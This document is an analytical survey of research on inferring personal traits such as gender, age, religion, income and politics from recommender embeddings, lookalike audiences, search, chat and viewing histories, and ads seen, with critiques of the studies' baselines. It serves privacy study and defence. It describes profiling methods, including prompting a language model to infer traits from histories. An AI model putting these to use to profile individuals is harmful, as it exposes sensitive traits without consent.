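To test whether a recommender's user embeddings contain information about a personal trait, researchers train the recommender on behaviour alone and then leave it unchanged. Next, they train a small classifier to predict the trait from the embeddings of people whose traits they know. If the classifier predicts the trait better than chance for people it has not seen, the embeddings contain information about that trait.

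Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *RAID*, did this with three common types of recommender. Their classifier was a small neural network that learned from 80% of the users and predicted the traits of the other 20%. They report balanced accuracy, which is the share of each group that the classifier gets right, averaged over the groups. Always giving the most common answer therefore scores no better than guessing. The ranges below cover the three recommenders:

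| Data | Users | Gender (guessing: 50%) | Age in three groups (guessing: 33%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens 1M (film ratings) | 6,040 | 70–75% | 57–62% |
| LFM-2B (music) | 19,972 | 62–68% | 33–34% |
| Last.fm 360K (music) | 130,046 | 71–73% | 54–58% |

The classifier recovered gender in all three datasets, though with many errors. It recovered age in two of them but did no better than chance in LFM-2B. Whether a classifier can infer a trait from an embedding therefore depends on the data as well as the method.

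The size of the embedding also affects how accurately traits can be inferred from it. On MovieLens, Resheff and colleagues recovered gender with 77.0% accuracy from embeddings of 10 numbers and 77.8% from embeddings of 50, against a majority baseline of 71.7%. For age in seven groups, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 44.9%, against a baseline of 34.7%.

Embeddings can reveal traits even when the training task does not involve clicks. In *Large-scale Gender/Age Prediction of Tumblr Users*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2020) used word2vec, which makes an embedding of each word from the words that appear near it. They treated each Tumblr blog and the blogs it follows as a sentence, which gave every blog an embedding of 50 numbers. A logistic regression on these numbers predicted gender with an AUC of 0.84, almost the same as the 0.85 from a much larger set of features that included posts, tags, likes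 and the followed blogs themselves.

A company that knows some users' traits can also train the embeddings to predict those traits. Resheff and Shahar (2018), in *Fusing Multifaceted Transaction Data for User Modeling and Demographic Prediction*, tested this on the bank transactions of 682,799 users of a financial management product. Accuracy was 86% for gender, compared with 68% from always guessing the most common category, and 75% for marital status, compared with 46%. For education, even direct training barely beat this baseline, with 69.2% accuracy compared with 68.6%.

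An outsider may be able to infer traits without the embeddings. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) inferred them from the items that a system recommended to each user. On MovieLens, the best accuracy was 76% for gender and 47% for age, which was split into seven groups. These results were close to what Resheff and colleagues got from the embeddings.

*Encoded but Exposed* (2026) casts doubt on Resheff and Shahar's suggestion that a company could protect privacy by using embeddings in place of raw transactions. The paper studied item embeddings made by language models and found that one can often work out which items they represent, which can help re-identify users.

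### Meta's advertising model

The system that Xiong and colleagues describe includes the largest user model Meta runs. It splits the work into two stages because it has only milliseconds to choose an ad, and processing a long history takes longer.

A large model processes the user's history in advance. In the experiments, histories ranged from 500 to 5,000 actions. In the deployed system, the model compresses thousands of events into an embedding of 2,048 numbers, which Meta stores and updates mainly when the user makes a purchase or takes another action that advertisers value (a conversion). When Meta needs to choose an ad, a smaller model combines the stored embedding with the candidate ad, details such as the time and device, and up to about 400 recent events of each kind. It outputs probabilities, such as the chance of a click or a conversion, which Meta uses to rank the ads and set prices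 in the ad auction.

Longer histories improved the predictions, especially in larger models, and events from far back still had some influence. When histories were limited to 1,000 events, an even mix of ad views and conversions worked better than either kind alone. Conversions are more informative about a person, but they are rare, so a list of 1,000 of them reaches back far enough to include interests the person may no longer have.

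The model also did better when each event included an embedding of the item's content. Meta's Llama language models produced some of these embeddings. Content embeddings can place two ads on the same subject close together even if no user has seen both. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) adds that these embeddings are especially useful for new ads, which have no record of clicks.

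In tests on Facebook's Feed and Reels, the two-stage system raised conversions by 4.3%. It is now part of GEM, Meta's main model for recommending ads. According to Meta's *Training GEM at LLM Scale* (2026), GEM has trillions of embedding parameters and trains on user histories, each divided into hundreds to tens of thousands of units called tokens.

Xiong and colleagues evaluated predictions of clicks and conversions, not of traits. They note that the large model processes a history without knowing which ads will come up, so the compressed version keeps only long-range signals that are relevant to many ads. Age and gender are plausible examples, but the model does not have to infer them from behaviour alone, because its inputs include user demographics. Meta (2025) lists age and location among GEM's inputs.

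### Quasi-social networks

Advertisers could find similar users without embeddings. Provost, Dalessandro and colleagues (2009) linked browsers that had visited the same pages on social networking sites, and called the result a quasi-social network. They did not collect the identities of the browsers or the content of the pages.

*Machine Learning for Display Advertising* (Provost, 2010) describes data covering about 10 million browsers and 100 million pages over 90 days, in which each browser had 20 to 40 neighbours on average. For each of 15 brands, the researchers marked as seeds about 100,000 browsers whose users had acted in a way that showed interest in the brand. They then scored the other browsers by how closely they were linked to the seeds, using measures such as the number of different pages they had in common. A logistic regression combined several of these measures into one score.

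In later campaigns, browsers with strong links to the seeds visited the advertiser's site at a median of five times the baseline rate. For a mobile phone brand, Provost asked Quantcast for profiles of the seeds and their close neighbours. Both groups tended to be female, Hispanic, young, low-income and without a college education, so the links had matched them on all five traits without anyone having recorded those traits. This is only one campaign, and Provost warned against reading the method as demographic targeting, since people with the same demographics often have different interests.

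The network also seemed to reflect real friendships. The researchers guessed which page was each user's own and counted two people as friends if they had visited each other's pages. The scores ranked a friend of a seed above a random other browser 96% of the time, and 81% of the time when the comparison included only browsers already linked to a seed.

### How lookalike audiences work

A lookalike audience starts with a list of people, often an advertiser's customers. Google's *Use Lookalike segments in Demand Gen campaigns as a Targeting Constraint* says that an advertiser can combine up to ten lists, which must contain more than 100 active people whom Google can match to its users.

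The platform then scores how similar other users are to this starting group. Google does not give its formula there, but *Real-time Attention Based Look-alike Model for Recommender System* (2019) gives the one behind article recommendations in the Chinese app WeChat:

score = 0.3 × cos(u, g) + 0.7 × cos(u, l)

Here u is the user's embedding, g summarises the whole starting group, and l is a second summary that gives more weight to the members most relevant to this user. The cosine (cos) is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

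The last step is to set a cut-off for who is included in the audience. Google offers advertisers the most similar 2.5%, 5% or 10% of users in a location. *Audience Prospecting for Dynamic-Product-Ads in Native Advertising* (2023) explains how a system can turn such a percentage into a minimum score. The system scores a sample of users, records each user's highest score for any of the advertiser's products, and finds the score that the chosen share of users exceed. This kind of cut-off fixes the audience's size but not how similar its members are, so the top 5% may not closely resemble a starting group whose members have little in common.

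A search for similar customers can select for a trait that the shop never specified. In the toy example, suppose Anna and Beth have both bought a certain tea, and the shop wants to find more customers like them. The average of their embeddings is (1, 0), because their different tastes in tents and office chairs cancel out. The customer who viewed only iron tablets has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with that average, while Carl and Dan both have −0.55, so the search would select women.

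Cut-offs are no longer always strict. Search Engine Land reported that from March 2026 Google would treat them as suggestions in its Demand Gen campaigns, so that its system could also show the ads to other people it predicted would buy. Advertisers can opt out. In September, PPC Land's *Google Video campaigns gain the Lookalike reach controls Demand Gen lost* reported that strict cut-offs still applied to video campaigns.

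Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether lookalike audiences on Facebook share the traits of the starting group. After a lawsuit over housing ads, Facebook had introduced a version of its lookalike tool that ignored age, gender, postcode and several other profile fields. The researchers built starting groups of 10,000 people from public voter records, used each group to make one audience with the standard tool and one with the restricted version, and ran the same ad to both.

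When the starting group was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad through the ordinary lookalike audience and 91.2% through the version that ignored gender. When the starting group was all aged 18 to 24, the average age of the people reached was 21.9 with both versions. Ad delivery also skews results, and a starting group that was half men led to an audience of about 70% men, but this affected both versions. Removing the gender field made little difference because the rest of the data contained much of the same information.

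### Removing a trait from an embedding

Since deleting the field is not enough, researchers have tried to remove the trait from the embedding itself. The most common method is adversarial training. While the recommender learns to predict clicks, a second network, the adversary, learns to predict the trait from the user embedding. Training then changes the embedding in a way that helps the recommender and hinders the adversary. Resheff and colleagues write the update as

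u ← u − α [∂L(click)/∂u − λ ∂L(trait)/∂u]

L(click) is the recommender's loss, L(trait) is the adversary's, and α is the step size. Because of the minus sign before λ, each step makes the adversary worse at predicting the trait. A larger λ puts more weight on hiding the trait, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary recommender.

On MovieLens, with embeddings of 10 numbers and λ = 0.1, this reduced the accuracy of gender recovery from 77.0% to 71.3%, slightly below the majority baseline. Recommendations became only a little less accurate. The last film a user had watched, which the researchers had kept out of training, appeared in the top ten recommendations for 2.88% of users instead of 3.05%.

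Ganhör, Penz and colleagues (2022), in *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training*, got a less complete result on the same film data. After training, they froze the recommender and trained a new classifier on its embeddings. This classifier still recovered gender with a balanced accuracy of 57% on the film data, down from 71%, and 61% on music data, down from 72%. It consistently outperformed the adversary used in training, so fooling the adversary did not prove that the trait was gone.

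Part of the disagreement may come from how accuracy was measured. A classifier that detects only a weak sign of gender may score highest by predicting "male" almost every time, which only matches the majority baseline. Ganhör and colleagues balanced the training data and used balanced accuracy, which makes weak signs easier to detect.

Adversarial training can also make gender easier to recover. With embeddings of 50 numbers and λ = 1, Resheff and colleagues recovered gender with 86% accuracy, compared with 78% when they had not tried to hide it. They suspected unstable training. Feng and colleagues saw a larger increase on Last.fm 360K, where adversarial training of one recommender raised the balanced accuracy of gender recovery from 72% to 98%. One possible reason is that the training rewards wrong answers from the adversary, not just uncertain ones. If training moves women's embeddings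 to where the adversary expects men's, and vice versa, the adversary fails, but a new classifier can easily learn the swapped positions.

Feng and colleagues compared adversarial training with three alternatives. The first adds random noise to the embeddings, and the second adjusts them after training to bring the groups closer together. The third, their own method RAID, moves the embeddings of all groups towards a common distribution during training. The table gives average relative reductions over four datasets. Recommendation quality is a score (NDCG) for how near the top of the list a model puts an item the user chose.

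| Method | Reduction in balanced accuracy of trait recovery | Reduction in recommendation quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 19% | 59% |
| Adjustment after training | 22% | 9% |
| Adversarial training | 13% | 15% |
| RAID | 29% | 6% |

The reductions in trait recovery look modest partly because a classifier can reach 50% balanced accuracy on gender by guessing. A fall from 75% to 50% is a reduction of only a third, but it removes all usable information about gender. RAID reduced accuracy on gender to the level of guessing on MovieLens and LFM-2B with all three recommenders. On Last.fm 360K, a classifier could still recover gender from one of the three recommenders with a balanced accuracy of 64%.

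These methods hide only the traits their designers choose, and Resheff and colleagues point out that removing everything associated with people's choices would leave nothing to base recommendations on. Adversarial training also needs examples of the trait, so a platform that wanted to hide its users' religion would first have to know the religion of some of them.

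## What language models infer from search and viewing histories

Predicting a trait from a history used to require labelled examples. Kosinski and colleagues, for instance, got theirs from Facebook users who provided both their Likes and their traits. A language model, which learns to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, needs no such examples. Anyone who has a person's history can paste it into the model, ask for that person's gender or religion, and get an answer.

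This works because many links between behaviour and traits appear in ordinary text. Pages containing the phrase "namaz ka tarika" (how to perform the Muslim prayer) probably also mention Muslims, and many forum posts about choosing a wedding dress are written by women who mention that they are women. The model learns these links by learning which words go together. It can apply them to any record in text form, such as searches, video titles, chat messages or descriptions of the ads someone saw.

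A classifier trained on labelled histories from a group learns how common each trait is in that group, as well as which signals predict it. A language model has only the base rates implied by its training text, so when a history contains few clues, it may make a guess that suits a different population.

In an early result from 2023, Staab and colleagues found that a language model could predict private traits from people's online posts with 85% accuracy on its first guess (cited in Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, *Big Help or Big Brother?*, 2025). Posts tend to be longer and more personal than searches, so this result is weak evidence of how accurately a model could predict traits from a search history.

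### Four kinds of history from the same people

In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) directly compared chat logs with search and video histories, and they say they were the first to do so. In February 2026 they collected complete ChatGPT histories through Clickworker, a platform for paid online tasks. Their main analysis covers 1,057 users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan whose age, gender and country they knew.

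Of the donors' 1.24 million messages, 34.5% contained personal information, and the median user disclosed some within the first 14% of their history. Most of this information was indirect. Work and education made up 25% of these messages and habits 19%, while statements of age made up 1.5% and statements of gender 0.3%.

To find out what a model could infer without users' descriptions of themselves, the researchers first used Llama-3.3-70B, an open model Meta released in 2024, to flag messages containing such descriptions ("I am a single mom of two"). They removed those messages and gave the rest to the same model. In the prompt, they called it an expert demographic predictor and asked for two or three sentences of reasoning followed by an answer. For age and gender, they also listed the allowed answers.

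The scores are weighted F1, which is the F1 for each group averaged in proportion to the group's size.

| Trait | Always the most common answer | Classifier trained on labelled histories | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Age, four brackets | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |

The classifier used word counts, writing style and topics. The language model had no labelled histories, but it beat the classifier clearly on gender and country and narrowly on age. The classifier's score for country is oddly low, since word counts should easily separate Brazilians writing in Portuguese from everyone else. A better classifier might have closed some of the gap.

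The paper is also inconsistent about whether the researchers removed place names. Its introduction says they did, but its methods section describes using the name detector only to study what users disclosed. If place names stayed in, some of the country predictions were easy.

For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers also had Google searches, YouTube searches and YouTube watch histories, along with answers to a longer survey. They gave the model one kind of history at a time:

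| Trait | Google Search | YouTube searches | YouTube videos watched | ChatGPT | Always the most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Religion | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.71 | not reported |
| Education | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.78 | not reported |
| Monthly income | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | not reported |
| Vote in 2024 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.52 | not reported |
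| Age | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.22 |

Search histories gave the best results for gender, religion and income, while ChatGPT histories gave the best results for age, education and voting. Watch histories gave the worst results for five of the six traits. Zaman and Garimella attribute this to passive viewing, since people type searches deliberately but a video may play automatically.

Religion was easiest to infer from YouTube searches because people looked for prayers and hymns by name. When they did not, the model could still use proxies, such as whether someone typed in Urdu or Hindi script or searched for Pakistani or Indian dramas. The model treated searches for business software and premium services as signs of high income. It often underestimated the income of rich people, because they also search for directions and entertainment, and overestimated the income of students who looked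 up expensive goods or professional certificates.

### What the scores are worth

The 0.90 for gender looks better than it is. Of the 212 people, 174 were men, so a system that always answered "male" would be right 82% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.90 for men and 0 for women, which gives a weighted F1 of

0.90 × 174/212 + 0 × 38/212 = 0.74

From Google searches, the model inferred gender correctly for about 91% of people. It correctly identified 23 of the 38 women from Google searches, 22 from YouTube searches, 20 from ChatGPT and 18 from watch histories, so the ranking of the four sources for gender depends on a difference of five women.

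The mix of men and women also explains why the model scored 0.88 for gender on the Indian users' ChatGPT histories but only 0.76 on the full group's. It correctly identified similar shares of the women in each group, 53% in the Indian group and 50% in the full group. But women made up a smaller share of the Indian group, so misidentifying them lowered its score less.

When the model predicted age from Google searches, its weighted F1 was 0.44, twice the baseline. But its accuracy was about 45% with searches and about 41% with watch histories, compared with 39% for always answering "18 to 24".

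The paper doesn't give enough information to calculate baselines for the other four traits. If 80% of the donors were Hindu, roughly the share in India as a whole, always answering "Hindu" would score 0.71. Only the 0.83 from YouTube searches would then be clearly better than guessing. If 80% had a degree, the same would be true of education, where the best score was 0.78. If half had voted for the ruling party, always naming that party would score 0.33, which is higher than the model scored with watch histories.

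These results also come from an open model from 2024. The researchers compared it with three smaller open models on 100 predictions for each trait, and accuracy rose steadily with size, from 62% to 76% for gender and from 38% to 51% for age. Current models are far more capable, so unless they refuse the request, they can probably infer more from the same histories, though they can't recover information the histories don't contain.

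### How much history the model needed

The researchers gave the model the first 5% of each history, then the first 10%, and so on up to the whole. For each person, they recorded the earliest point from which the prediction was correct and stayed correct. For the 212 Indian users, they report the averages for two traits:

| History | Gender | Age |
| --- | --- | --- |
| YouTube searches | 7.1% | 9.0% |
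| YouTube videos watched | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| Google Search | 10.3% | 12.1% |
| ChatGPT | 12.0% | 15.7% |

These figures make the task look easier than it was. The averages presumably leave out people for whom the model never settled on the right answer, since their histories contain no point at which it did. A system that always answered "male" would also appear to identify every man from the first 5% of his history. For the full group of 1,057, ChatGPT's average for age was 53.8%, and the paper does not explain why this differs from the 15.7% figure.

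The model generally became more accurate as it read more of a person's ChatGPT history. In the full group, it was right about gender for 73% of people after reading 5% of their history and 76% after reading all of it, compared with 66% for always answering "male". Most of its small advantage over that baseline therefore came from the first 5%. For country, accuracy rose from 59% to 81%, and for age from 43% to 52%. More history didn't always help, though. The model correctly identified the country of 94% of Brazilians after reading a quarter of their messages but only 81% after reading them all.

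### Four stereotypes and the errors they caused

Because the model gave reasons for its answers, Zaman and Garimella could look for patterns in its mistakes. They read 600 of its explanations from the ChatGPT histories and found four recurring assumptions:

| What the history contained | What the model assumed | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, Linux, networking, finance | The user is a man | Classified 165 of 360 women as men, but only 56 of 697 men as women |
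| Software development, cybersecurity | The user lives in the US or UK | Correctly placed 53% of Pakistanis and 75% of Nigerians |
| Fluent English without local slang or currency | The user lives in the US | Added to the errors for Pakistanis and Nigerians |
| Modern software, career tools, informal language | The user is young | Identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over |

Recall was 0.50 for women and 0.89 for men. Among the 212 Indian users, the model also failed to identify any of the 18 people aged 45 or over, whichever of the four histories it used. The older people it misjudged included those who discussed 3D modelling software.

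The model also took searches for skincare, bridal wear and recipes as signs of a woman, and searches for cricket, vehicle maintenance and engineering exams as signs of a man. It therefore misclassified women who looked up motorcycles or whiskey and men who looked up romantic Bollywood songs or crafts.

Showing that the stereotypes caused the errors is harder. A language model's stated reasons are not always what produced its answer. Uneven groups also produce uneven errors without any prejudice. Two-thirds of the users were men and only 6% were 45 or over, so even a well-calibrated model would tend to choose "male" and a younger bracket when unsure. Showing that the model gave too much weight to coding would require knowing how much more often the men in this group asked about it than the women did, which the paper doesn't report.

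The model named the US or the UK as the country of 113 people, although the group included no Americans or Britons. The prompt did not list the group's four countries. When a user wrote good English and mentioned no local details, the model probably relied on a base rate from its training text that was wrong for these users.

The paper overstates this pattern when it says that the model took about half of the Pakistanis and a quarter of the Nigerians for Americans or Britons. The model misplaced about 140 people from these two countries, more than the 113 people it placed in the US or UK in total. Its precision for India implies that it wrongly placed about 60 people there, so it probably mistook many Pakistanis for Indians.

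The errors affect some people more than others. Zaman and Garimella argue that people who fit the model's assumptions, such as a young male programmer in India, lose their privacy, while people who don't, such as a woman in the same job, get a false description.

### AI assistants in the browser

The people in that study chose to donate their histories. AI browser assistants, which are extensions that summarise web pages and answer questions about them, can collect similar data while someone browses. Vekaria and colleagues audited ten popular assistants for Google Chrome by recording what each sent over the network.

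Several AI browser assistants sent the full content of pages to their own servers, including pages from a university health portal. Merlin also sent what the user typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a tax website. Perplexity sent only the page's address. Its servers then fetched the page without the user's login, so they could not see private records.

The researchers then tested whether the assistants built profiles. They invented a rich man from Southern California who was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports, and revealed his traits in three ways. After each, they asked the assistant five yes-or-no questions, such as "Am I rich?", and had it suggest three holiday activities. They repeated the questions in a new tab to see whether the assistant remembered the answers outside the original conversation. In a control test, they asked the questions without revealing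 anything first.

| Test | How the researchers revealed the traits | Assistants that carried traits into a new tab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search | Typed statements such as "I live in Beverly Hills" into Google or the assistant | ChatGPT for Google, Copilot, Monica and Sider, for all five traits |
| Browse | Visited ten web pages, two for each trait, without using the assistant | MaxAI, for age and interests |
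| Summarise | Asked the assistant to summarise the same ten pages | Copilot and Sider, for location and interests |

The search test produced the strongest results, but it measured memory more than inference because the researchers had stated the traits outright. In the browsing and summarising tests, the assistants had to infer the traits from web pages, and few could. After browsing, Merlin also inferred the interest in horses but did not carry it into a new tab. No assistant inferred gender or wealth from the pages, even though the pages meant to suggest wealth listed vintage cars worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?*.

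Some of the positive answers were not inferences. In the control test, Monica and Sider already answered that the user was born in the 1980s and liked equestrian sports, possibly because they treated the questions as information about the user. Both gave the same answers after browsing, so the visits apparently had no effect on them. Sider's answer about interests after the summaries is therefore also weak evidence of inference, though its answer about location was new.

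The audit shows that a few assistants could carry inferred traits from one site to another in early 2025. It tested one invented person, whose traits the researchers had made unusually obvious, and used each extension's default model, often GPT-4o mini. Newer models might do better with the same pages.

### Gemini and the Google account

Google already stores many people's searches, emails and viewing histories, so it does not need an extension to collect them. In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Woodward (2026) announced a feature that lets Gemini, Google's AI assistant, use these records to answer questions. It started as a US test in January 2026, and users have to turn it on and choose which apps to connect.

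According to 9to5Google's *Gemini rolling out ‘Personal Intelligence’ beta that uses Gmail* (2026), Gemini can draw on Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Photos, YouTube watch history and search services including Shopping, News, Maps, Flights and Hotels. Google says Gemini can use search data only if the Web & App Activity setting, which saves a person's activity on Google services, is on, and YouTube data only if YouTube History is on.

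AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, has a similar feature. In Google's example, someone is looking for clothes for a trip, and AI Mode might use their photos or past purchases in Gmail to adapt its answer to their hobbies, interests, preferred brands and taste in restaurants. The person doesn't have to state these preferences, so they are inferred data.

A person's emails and photos are usually far too much for a model to read at once. MediaPost reports that Google uses a technique called "context packing", which picks out relevant pieces and puts them into the model's working memory. The model's conclusions about someone therefore depend partly on which pieces the system picks. If the system finds a receipt for a child's bicycle but not the message saying it was for a niece, the model might infer that the person is a parent. eWeek's *Google AI Mode Uses Gmail, Photos to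 Personalize Search Results* reports that Google warns that AI Mode can misunderstand context, and that Google says it does not train its models directly on emails or photo libraries.

Combining sources can also make an inference more reliable. For example, an email from a maternity clinic could help show whether a search for compression socks came from a nurse or a pregnant person.

Google's privacy policy had long ruled out using content from Gmail, Drive or Photos to personalise ads, but a version that took effect on October 16, 2026 added an exception. According to *The ad exception for Gmail and Photos data in Google's privacy policy* (2026), it applies only to people who choose to make this data available to other Google services that support personalised ads, for example through Personal Intelligence. Osmundson (2026) reports in *Google Privacy Update Lets Connected Apps Shape AI Mode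 Ads* that information from connected apps can now influence the ads in AI Mode.

*Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks for restaurants near a hotel they have booked. Search could find the reservation in Gmail and suggest places nearby, and the same information might affect which ads the person sees. Google says it does not give advertisers names or email addresses without permission. Users can disconnect the apps, but Sood notes that data already saved in their Search Services History may remain, even if they delete the original email or photo.

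### Can people foresee an inference and prevent it?

Controls like these help most when people know what a model could infer from their data. Wang and Feamster's *Beyond PII* (2026) tested whether 240 Americans knew this. An earlier version of the study, Wang, Taft and colleagues' *Beyond PII* (2025), describes the method in detail. Each participant read four short comments from a set of 32 artificial ones. A language model could infer one of eight traits, such as age, occupation or place of birth, from each comment, and participants rated how likely it was that a model could infer each trait.

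Participants recognised the right trait 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). Only 8% got all four right, and 14% got none. They also often expected inferences that the comments did not support, so they were not simply underestimating the model.

The researchers then told participants which trait the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide that trait without changing the comment's meaning. They gave the same task to ChatGPT and ran the comments through Rescriber, a tool that finds personal details and replaces them with placeholders or makes them more general. A rewrite succeeded if a language model could no longer infer the trait.

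| Who or what rewrote the comment | Successful rewrites |
| --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using more general words | 12% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it detected something to change. The tool is designed to remove explicit personal details, but often something else in the comment reveals the trait.

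Rewrites failed when they left the important clue in place. One comment said that people respected the writer more for "driving them around", and the model inferred that the writer was a taxi driver. A participant's rewrite about giving people rides didn't prevent this, but ChatGPT's rewrite, which removed the driving altogether, did. In another comment, about a ghost in the Munich Residenz, ChatGPT changed the name to "a famous palace", but the executed monarch and ornate halls still pointed to Munich. A participant hid the location by writing about a "local ghost story spot" and an executed man.

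To compare strategies, the researchers examined 124 of the participants' rewrites, some of which used more than one:

| Strategy | Share of rewrites that used it | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Leaving something out | 33% | 63% |
| Using more general terms | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant details | 10% | 58% |

The success rates are higher than the overall 28% because the researchers chose similar numbers of successful and failed rewrites. These rates are useful for comparing strategies, but not for estimating how often each would work in practice. The figure for ambiguity comes from only about 14 rewrites.

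Protecting a whole history would probably be harder. Participants only had to change one short comment, and the researchers had told them which trait to hide. In a long history, other signals can still reveal a trait after a person removes one, as Goethals and colleagues found with Facebook Likes. Searches are also hard to make vague, because someone who needs the prayer times at a particular mosque has to search for that mosque.

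## What ads shown and sites contacted reveal

An observer can sometimes infer a person's traits without seeing any part of their history, by looking at something the history has shaped. Suppose someone searches for the prayer times at a mosque and later sees ads for halal meat and trips to Mecca. An observer who saw only those ads, or only the names of the sites that the person's computer contacted, could make a good guess at the person's religion.

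The ads a person sees usually reveal less than the activity behind them, because platforms ignore much of what people do and advertisers often have nothing to sell that relates to it. But a platform may choose ads using months of activity and whatever the user stated at sign-up, so even a handful of ads can reflect conclusions that an observer couldn't draw from their own data.

### Rebuilding a profile from its ads

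In *Betrayed by Your Ads!* (2012), Castelluccia, Kaafar and Tran showed that the ads a person sees can reveal their interests. Google gave each browser a profile of interests, such as "Travel", based on the sites it had visited, and users could look up their own profile. The researchers collected lists of visited sites from 40 volunteers and created a Google profile from 30 of each person's sites. They then opened between 5 and 25 other sites and tried to rebuild the profile from the ads that appeared there.

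One test imitated an employer who watches what an employee does at work. The researchers chose new sites on a subject outside the person's interests and discarded ads that matched the page or that Google showed to everyone. With 15 new sites, the interests inferred from the remaining ads were right 79% of the time and covered 58% of the profile, compared with 14% and 9% for interests inferred from the sites themselves.

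These figures are for broad subjects. For exact categories, only 13% of the interests inferred from ads were right, so the employer might learn that someone was interested in travel but not what kind of travel. The researchers had also visited each of the first 30 sites 15 times to make sure it affected the profile, which probably made the ads more revealing than they would be after ordinary browsing.

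Ads were usually sent unencrypted then, so anyone on the same network could read them. Today an observer would more likely need access to the browser, which many extensions have.

### A language model reads 435,314 Facebook ads

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could infer people's personal traits from the ads they saw. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied hiding Likes.) The data came from the Australian Ad Observatory, whose volunteers answered a questionnaire about themselves and installed a browser plugin that recorded the ads they saw on Facebook between 2021 and 2023. After filtering, the data covered 435,314 ad views by 891 people, an average of about 490 each.

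The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, without training it on any labelled examples. It worked in three stages:

1. It described each ad in words, including its message, tone, product category and any brands or places it named.
2. It read the descriptions for one session, a continuous period on Facebook with about seven ads on average. It then guessed six traits and wrote a short summary of its reasons.
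3. It read the summaries from all of a person's sessions and made a final guess at each trait.

Human reviewers checked 100 of the descriptions and found a factual error in one. The last stage is more prone to error, because the model no longer has the ads and relies on its own earlier interpretations. If it has written "probably a homeowner over 50" in twenty summaries, it is unlikely to revise that guess.

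The method can work because Facebook selects ads partly by predicting who will respond, which can skew an ad's audience towards one group even if the advertiser did not ask for that. Facebook also has the age and gender that users state in their profiles, so when the model infers these traits correctly, it may sometimes be recovering what users told Facebook, as reflected in the ads they were shown.

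Political preference raises a similar question, because some of the ads may have reached the volunteers through targeting options that no longer exist. The volunteers' data began in 2021, and in 2022 Meta stopped letting advertisers select people by sensitive interests such as political beliefs, religious practices and health causes.

### Accuracy against a fair baseline

Chen and colleagues compared the model with a guess based on national statistics, which always named the most common group in Australia. But the volunteers were unusual Australians. Most were men, more than three-quarters had a degree, and only 3% preferred the Liberal–National Coalition, one of the country's two main political forces. The national guess therefore did very badly on some traits. A fairer baseline is to name the most common answer among the volunteers, which one can calculate from the counts in the paper:

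| Trait | National guess | Always the volunteers' most common answer | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 36% | 64% | 75–76% |
| Age, seven brackets | 21% | 21% | 41% |
| Employment, three groups | 57% | 57% | 62% |
| Education, three levels | 22% | 42% | 44–45% |
| Party, five answers | 3% | 37% | 40–42% |
| Income, twelve brackets | 9% | 16% | 9% |

The ranges cover two versions of the prompt, one of which added information about Australia. The employment results leave out retired people, who made up a quarter of the volunteers.

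The model's clearest success was predicting age. Its guesses were off by 0.85 brackets on average, compared with 1.63 for always guessing the middle bracket. Most brackets covered ten years.

For party and education, most of the model's apparent advantage over the national guess disappears. The model still detected some signal, since its macro F1 for party was 0.24 to 0.26, compared with 0.11 for always answering "Labor". But an observer who relied on its answers would be wrong about most people's party.

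The model named the correct income bracket less often than it would have by always choosing the most common one. Its guesses were off by 2.7 brackets on average, while always naming the middle bracket would have been off by 3.1. The ads therefore contained a little information about income. The paper's comparison makes it look like much more, because its baseline was random draws from national statistics, which were off by 4.1 brackets on average.

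The paper does not report gender results separately for men and women, but its figures imply that the model recognised almost all the women and only about six in ten of the men, so around 40% of the people it classified as women were men. Macro F1 was almost identical to accuracy, which with two groups happens only if the model is right about nearly the same number of people in each. It was right about roughly 650 people, which would mean about 325 men and 325 women, but there were only 318 women. Zaman and Garimella found the opposite error in ChatGPT histories, where their model classified half the women as men, so language models' errors do not always lean towards "male".

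### Comparison with human judges

The researchers also tested how well people could do the same task, using 100 sessions chosen to match the volunteers' demographic mix. Six people guessed the traits from the ads, and six language models guessed them from the written descriptions. The table shows three of the models. Its last column assumes that the 100 sessions had the same mix as the volunteers. Education has four levels here, and employment has five groups, including retired people.

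| Trait | Six people, average | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Always the most common answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 74% | 60% | 75% | 76% | 64% |
| Education | 34% | 47% | 51% | 46% | 42% |
| Employment | 38% | 51% | 53% | 51% | 42% |
| Age | 22% | 30% | 30% | 31% | 21% |
| Party | 25% | 32% | 31% | 25% | 37% |
| Income | 9% | 6% | 8% | 11% | 16% |

The models beat the people on education, employment and age. On gender, the best two models were only one or two sessions ahead of the human average, too small a difference to mean much. On party and income, both people and models did worse than someone who gave the same answer every time, so matching human judgement is not always impressive. The comparison is also imperfect because the people saw pictures and the models read text.

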